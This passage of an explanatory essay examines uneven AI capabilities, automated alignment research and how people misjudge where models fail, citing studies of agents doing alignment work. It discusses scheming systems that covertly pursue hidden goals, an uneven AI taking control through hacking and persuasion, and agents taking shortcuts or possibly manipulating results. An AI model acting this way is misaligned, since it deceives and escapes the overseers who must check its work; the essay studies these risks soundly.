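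The argument also assumes that the system can do any remote job, so it must be good at managing long projects, negotiating, and noticing when a plan has gone wrong. If it were poor at any of these, more copies might not help. On the different-profile view, Karnofsky's "merely human-level" system would therefore probably be superhuman in several ways, as in the three-skill example at the start, so his argument understates the danger it poses.

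Copies can share a blind spot. If each of 1,000 people has an independent 1% chance of noticing a trap, at least one almost certainly will. If a system's training has left it unable to notice the trap, 1,000 copies may all miss it, just as every copy of the Go program KataGo was vulnerable to the same cyclic attack. Three hundred million copies would therefore be less versatile than 300 million people, and defenders who found one serious weakness could use it against every copy. Giving the copies different instructions or extra training would reduce this problem.

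Karnofsky's argument depends less than the others on whether human-level AI shares human cognitive limits. A brain emulation would keep a human's working memory and biases, but its owners could still copy it and run it faster. Logos01, who defended the shared-limits view, also raised the prospect of trillions of such systems.

### Which research skills would have to arrive first?

Some AI safety plans rely on roughly human-level systems to do alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In 2023 OpenAI announced a team with such a plan, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team planned to build a trustworthy human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem, all within four years.

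In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith adopts the term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), which Leike used in 2022. Carlsmith defines it as AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building a safe superintelligence directly, and probably much easier. With one, research could go much faster than with people alone.

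Carlsmith divides research by how people judge the results. Some work only has to improve a number, such as a benchmark score. In what he calls normal science, people judge whether an experiment or a proof supports its conclusion. Conceptual research, such as philosophy and some of the thinking about future AI, has no decisive experiment or proof, and people have often failed to agree on which of it is good. He would automate the first two kinds of work and then use them to develop ways of checking the third.

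AI agents can already do some of the work that improves a number. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 up to 48 hours to reduce one fault in a small language model. The ten faults they studied included deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and obeying harmful requests in disguise. The agents invented training methods, tested them, and saw the scores on three to five benchmarks. The score on each was the share of the possible improvement achieved,

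(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

so a rise from 60% to 80% counted as 0.5. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any one of them is zero, so they couldn't succeed by improving on a single benchmark.

For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety submitted ideas for seven of the faults, after up to eight hours of work on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of search.

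But the contest favoured the agents. They tried roughly 150 methods and could learn from each score, while the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results. Picking the best of many noisy scores also inflates the winning score. If 150 methods were equally good, noise alone would still put the top score about 2.6 standard deviations above their true level. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and propose that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

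In an early trial closer to what Carlsmith has in mind, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released version. Since Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose between its attempts, the 65% may somewhat overstate how well the model did.

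Agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its running costs, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work.

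The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments. People helped only with things like a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. But the authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

| Part of the research | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Choosing hypotheses | Proposed reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own first ones |
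| Exploring | In one run, planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after 5 |
| Testing | Dropped ambitious ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data |
| Using criticism | Added caveats when AI reviewers objected, without rethinking the approach |
| Managing resources | Finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent |

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent used up its budget in just over two days, but most of the other problems recurred. Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The researchers disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

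The two studies suggest that AI systems are becoming good at engineering and at improving a given score before they become good at judging which results matter. This is a problem for safety because, as Carlsmith notes, much of the research that makes AI more capable consists of improving scores. Uneven systems might therefore speed up that research more than conceptual alignment research.

Carlsmith expects any AI capable of taking control from people to be capable of expert alignment research too, partly because it would eventually have to align its own successors. If so, people would probably have AI systems that could do useful alignment research for some time before any AI could take control. But an uneven system might be good enough at hacking and persuasion to take control first, and learn to align its successors later.

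Judgement is also hard to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could produce a convincing but wrong case that a new system is safe, even if the AI systems doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone. One reason is that these systems would make "alien mistakes", which human reviewers don't expect. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues think a human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it.

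Another reason is that AI researchers with the same training may make the same errors. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new system is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. Ten studies test for scheming. Each has a 50% chance of detecting it if it is present, and none gives false positives. If all ten found nothing and their errors were independent, the chance of scheming would fall to about 0.02%. If they all relied on the same assumption, and so succeeded or failed together, they would provide only as much evidence as one study, and the chance would be about 11%.

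An AI researcher whose strengths and weaknesses matched a human's would avoid some of these problems. Its judgement would develop along with its engineering skill, and experienced reviewers would recognise its mistakes. Carlsmith mentions brain emulation as an alternative to automated alignment research, because an emulated researcher might have human-like values from the start. But copies of one emulated researcher would still share blind spots and could produce more work than anyone had time to check.

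### Do people know where a system will fail?

Employers and reviewers have to guess how a system will do on tasks they haven't seen it attempt. With people, one ability is some evidence of another. If two skills have a correlation of 0.4, and someone is two standard deviations above average at one, the best guess is that they are 0.8 standard deviations above average at the other. For the hypothetical model B in the previous section, which scored +2 for knowledge and −2 for planning, the same reasoning would overestimate its planning by 2.8 standard deviations.

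In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa and colleagues studied how people make such guesses. They told people whether a person or a model had answered one question correctly, and asked how likely that person or model was to get another right. The judgements followed a predictable pattern, which the researchers call the human generalization function. They used this pattern to work out which questions people would give to different language models. When mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models could do worse on those questions than less capable ones.

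A better model could give worse results. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, so a model is worth using only when its chance of being right is above 90%. Users have 100 tasks of each of three types. One type, the deceptive tasks, looks easy to people but is hard for the models.

| Type of task | Weaker model's accuracy | Points from its use | Stronger model's accuracy | Points from its use |
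|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | +50 | 97% | +70 |
| Difficult | 40% | 0 (not used) | 95% | +50 |
| Deceptive | 40% | 0 (not used) | 70% | −200 |
| Total | | +50 | | −80 |

The stronger model is better at every type of task. But users see it succeed at difficult tasks, assume it can also handle the deceptive ones, and lose more on those than they gain on the rest. They don't make this mistake with the weaker model because they have seen it fail. If the penalty for a wrong answer were only 1 point, the stronger model would score 224 points and the weaker one 90.

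Vafa and colleagues studied people in aggregate, so their results don't show how much individuals differ. They also expected people to change their judgements as they learned more about language models. Learning may be difficult, though, because the models keep changing. In *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, Metz (2026) describes a software engineer who needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked several chatbots whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. Metz adds that many weaknesses people pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 have since disappeared, so a user who remembers them may now trust a model too little.

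Experts also misjudge AI systems. Before their experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation or policy to predict the results. Nine of the eleven who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix, but the agents solved nearly all their technical problems. Seven of the eleven who answered another expected the agents to select or manipulate results to make the findings look better, but the researchers found no significant cases. The experts were right about other weaknesses. For example, ten of the twelve expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid, and the agents did.

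An organisation can also choose the wrong system by relying on average benchmark scores. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) shows that a system does worse in use than on a benchmark when an organisation's most common tasks are the ones the system handles worst. If a system makes errors on 5% of ordinary tasks and 40% of unusual ones, its error rate is 8.5% on a benchmark where 10% of tasks are unusual, but 26% at a company where 60% are. Gans recommends that providers report results by type of task, so that each organisation can weight them to match its own work.

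Morris and colleagues similarly suggest showing users a system's profile, or having the system warn them when a task falls in a weak area, though they accept that the extra information might confuse people. If the shared-limits view were right, users would need less of this help, because they could judge a machine from a few examples about as well as they judge a new colleague. Their judgment would still be imperfect, since people have uneven abilities too.
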